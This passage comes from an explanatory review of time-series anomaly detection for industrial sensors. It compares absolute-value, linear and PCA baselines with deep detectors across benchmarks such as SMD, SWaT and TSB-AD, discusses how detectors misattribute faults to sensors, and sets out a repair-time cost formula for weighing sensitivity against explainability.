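Boggia and colleagues tried an even simpler method, which uses the absolute value of each reading as its anomaly score, without any model. If a score like this works, the anomalies are just unusually large readings. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect alerts and 0 for alerts unrelated to the labels. The detector with the ten flagged points has an MCC of exactly 0.

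| Data | Absolute value | Best neural detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMD, four servers | 0.924 | 0.967 |
| A single series based on SWaT | 0.804 | 0.807 |
| Mars rover | 0.430 | 0.935 |
| WADI | 0.153 | 0.825 |
| Drinking-water quality (GECCO) | 0.027 | 0.806 |
| Five other datasets | 0 | 0.381 to 0.964 |

A neural network adds almost nothing on the first two datasets but a lot on the rest, so these results support deep detectors more than they undermine them. But the absolute value is a weak baseline because it can't use the relations between sensors. PCA can use them, but Boggia and colleagues didn't include it.

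The SWaT results also show how much the threshold affects the score. In Boggia and colleagues' tests, the absolute value scored 0 on five datasets, including the full SWaT data. Sarfraz and colleagues used a very similar score, the overall size of the readings at each moment, and got a plain F1 of 0.782, but they used the test labels to choose the threshold. Boggia and colleagues estimated theirs from the distribution of scores, which is closer to what an engineer would have to do. On SMD, Boggia and colleagues got the higher result, 0.924, compared with a plain F1 of 0.404 for Sarfraz and colleagues. The two teams used different measures and data from different servers, and Boggia and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted points.

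### Larger benchmarks and their successors

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos built TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 datasets, to make such comparisons fairer. *No Scale Left Behind* lists three problems it was meant to fix: poor data, measures that exaggerate performance, and inconsistent ways of choosing each detector's settings. TSB-AD uses separate series for choosing settings and for the final test. According to *PaAno+* (2026), it also excludes point adjustment, and the final test covers 350 single series and 180 with several sensors. Later papers cite it to show both that simple methods perform well and that some problems still need deep models.

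Even this benchmark doesn't reproduce the conditions in a control room. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) follows the benchmark's usual procedure, which gives the detector the whole series before it scores any of it. The software rescales each series using the mean and standard deviation of all its readings, including those from after the anomaly, which an operator's detector wouldn't have yet.

Two papers from 2026 continue the comparison and reach different results. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) predict each reading as a weighted sum of earlier ones and use the squared error as the anomaly score. A single formula gives the best weights, so there is no gradual training that could go wrong. They report that this method matches or beats the leading deep detectors on a wide range of data, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

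They also offer a theoretical reason. Suppose the readings follow a stationary Gaussian process, meaning that any set of readings has a joint normal distribution and their relations don't change over time. The expected value of the next reading, given the last h readings, is then

m = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₕyₕ

where the y's are those readings and the weights α stay the same from one moment to the next. For data of this kind, a neural network with the same h readings can't make a better prediction on average. The proof therefore says nothing against neural networks in a plant like the building with the heating and cooling valve, where the relations do change. For several sensors, it also assumes that the forecast errors are equally large and unrelated to each other.

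*Normality Constraint Learning*, from October 2026, reports a case where a deep model beat a simple detector. It compared detectors by their average rank over several datasets, so lower is better. A one-line formula that measures how much the readings vary within a moving window had an average rank of 4.00, ahead of sophisticated deep detectors. The best detector in this comparison was UniTS, a large pretrained network adapted for anomaly detection with the paper's own technique, at 2.13. Without the technique, another pretrained model ranked behind the formula at 7.47; the technique improved its rank to 3.77.

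No detector leads on every metric, and researchers don't agree on which metric to use. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* examines 37 metrics and says it is still unclear which detectors perform best, largely because evaluation is flawed.

### Where deep networks do better

The most useful evidence in favour of deep detectors comes from SHAD. When Stanzione and colleagues killed a single storage node, the rest of the cluster took over its work and most metrics barely moved. Only the detectors trained on the 83 normal runs detected such faint failures, and the others apparently treated them as noise.

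Together, these runs amount to about two months of clean data under a constant workload. A plant with a steady routine could collect that much, but one that changes its products every week might not get two months of comparable data.

It is harder to tell how much of the advantage came from the networks and how much from the data. Stanzione and colleagues ran PCA without the normal runs, while Sarfraz and colleagues first fitted it to normal data, as they did with the networks. PCA might have done better on SHAD if it had been fitted to normal data there too. Two simpler methods learned from the normal runs: a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, and a method based on how the metrics vary together. Both finished outside the leading group, so the networks probably account for some of the advantage.

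The training data also has to be clean. Boggia and colleagues trained one of their networks on drinking-water data with and without the known anomalies, which made up only 1.43% of the data. Including them lowered the MCC from 0.760 to 0.631. An engineer who collects several months of supposedly normal data without checking it could lose much of the deep detector's expected advantage.

### Simple and still wrong about the sensor

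Even if a simple detector is just as accurate, it may not explain its alerts any better. PCA, for example, can rank a healthy sensor first because of smearing, so an engineer can check every step of the calculation and still go to the wrong sensor. For PCA, at least, Alcala and Qin's correction can fix this for single faults.

The linear forecaster's problem is instead its many weights. With 51 sensors and the last five readings from each, it needs 256 weights to predict one sensor and 13,056 to predict them all. Each prediction is a simple weighted sum, but few operators would accept a list of 256 terms as a reason.

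On SHAD, the clustering detector KMeansAD was among the best at detection but ranked the affected metrics no better than chance. Its rule is simple: a window is anomalous if it is far from the centre of its cluster. Such a rule can still attribute an anomaly to the wrong sensors. Suppose a system has two normal states, a light load at which all three sensors read 0 and a heavy load at which they all read 3. During a light load, sensor 1 fails and reads 5.

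| Sensor | Reading | Squared difference from light load | Squared difference from heavy load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (faulty) | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 2 (healthy) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 (healthy) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | | 25 | 22 |

The readings are closer to the heavy-load centre, so the detector compares them with it. Sensor 1, the only faulty sensor, then ranks last. The explanation is perfectly faithful, since it ranks the sensors by the differences that make up the score. An operator who knew the load was light couldn't see the mistake from the ranking alone, but could if the display also showed which centre the detector had used.

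This probably didn't happen on SHAD, where the workload was the same in every run. KMeansAD isn't trained separately on normal runs, so it may have formed some clusters from readings taken during the failure. The distance from the centre of such a cluster wouldn't show what is abnormal. Stanzione and colleagues don't report which centres KMeansAD used.

Detectors based on handwritten rules or single-series discords avoid most of these problems because their reasons involve only a few quantities, but they are also the ones that did badly on plants with many sensors. The trade-off between accuracy and explainability is therefore partly real, but it is between detectors that use a few sensors and detectors that combine many. Replacing a deep network with a linear model may reduce accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't by itself give the operator a better reason.

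### Fewer detections, faster repairs

A plant doesn't necessarily need the detector that finds the most faults. What it loses also depends on how long people take to deal with the ones it finds. If a detector catches a share r of the faults, each detected fault costs t hours and each missed one costs m hours, the average loss per fault is

r × t + (1 − r) × m

Suppose a deep detector catches 90% of faults, but its alerts contain so little information that each fault it catches takes six hours to trace and repair. A simpler detector catches 80%, and the reasons it gives cut that time to three hours. With either detector, a missed fault leads to a loss of 20 hours. The average loss per fault is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4 hours with the deep detector and 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 hours with the simpler one.

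The simpler detector is better as long as a missed fault loses the plant less than 30 hours. That may well be true of a slow leak in a cooling circuit, but it isn't true of a bearing fault that could destroy a turbine, so the plant should choose the more sensitive detector for the bearing. The formula leaves out the time that clear reasons would save staff on false alarms.

Explanations might also improve the detector over time. Der and colleagues suggest that if many false alarms have the same explanation, a user could suppress all alerts of that kind, but they leave testing this to future work. The idea applies Rudin's point about finding mistakes in a model one understands. A suppression rule would have to be narrow, or it could hide a real fault with the same explanation.

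Nobody seems to have measured whether a less sensitive but more explainable detector leads to faster repairs overall. The comparisons of detectors all used recorded data, so the researchers could not time anyone's response. The experiments with factory workers and radiologists compared the same model with and without an explanation. Microsoft's results with ImDiffusion cover only detection.

A plant could compare a simpler detector with a more complex one by alternating between them weekly and recording the time from the start of each fault to its repair. It would have to include the faults that the active detector missed, since the simpler detector's drawback is that it misses more of them. With few faults a year, the trial might need several similar plants.
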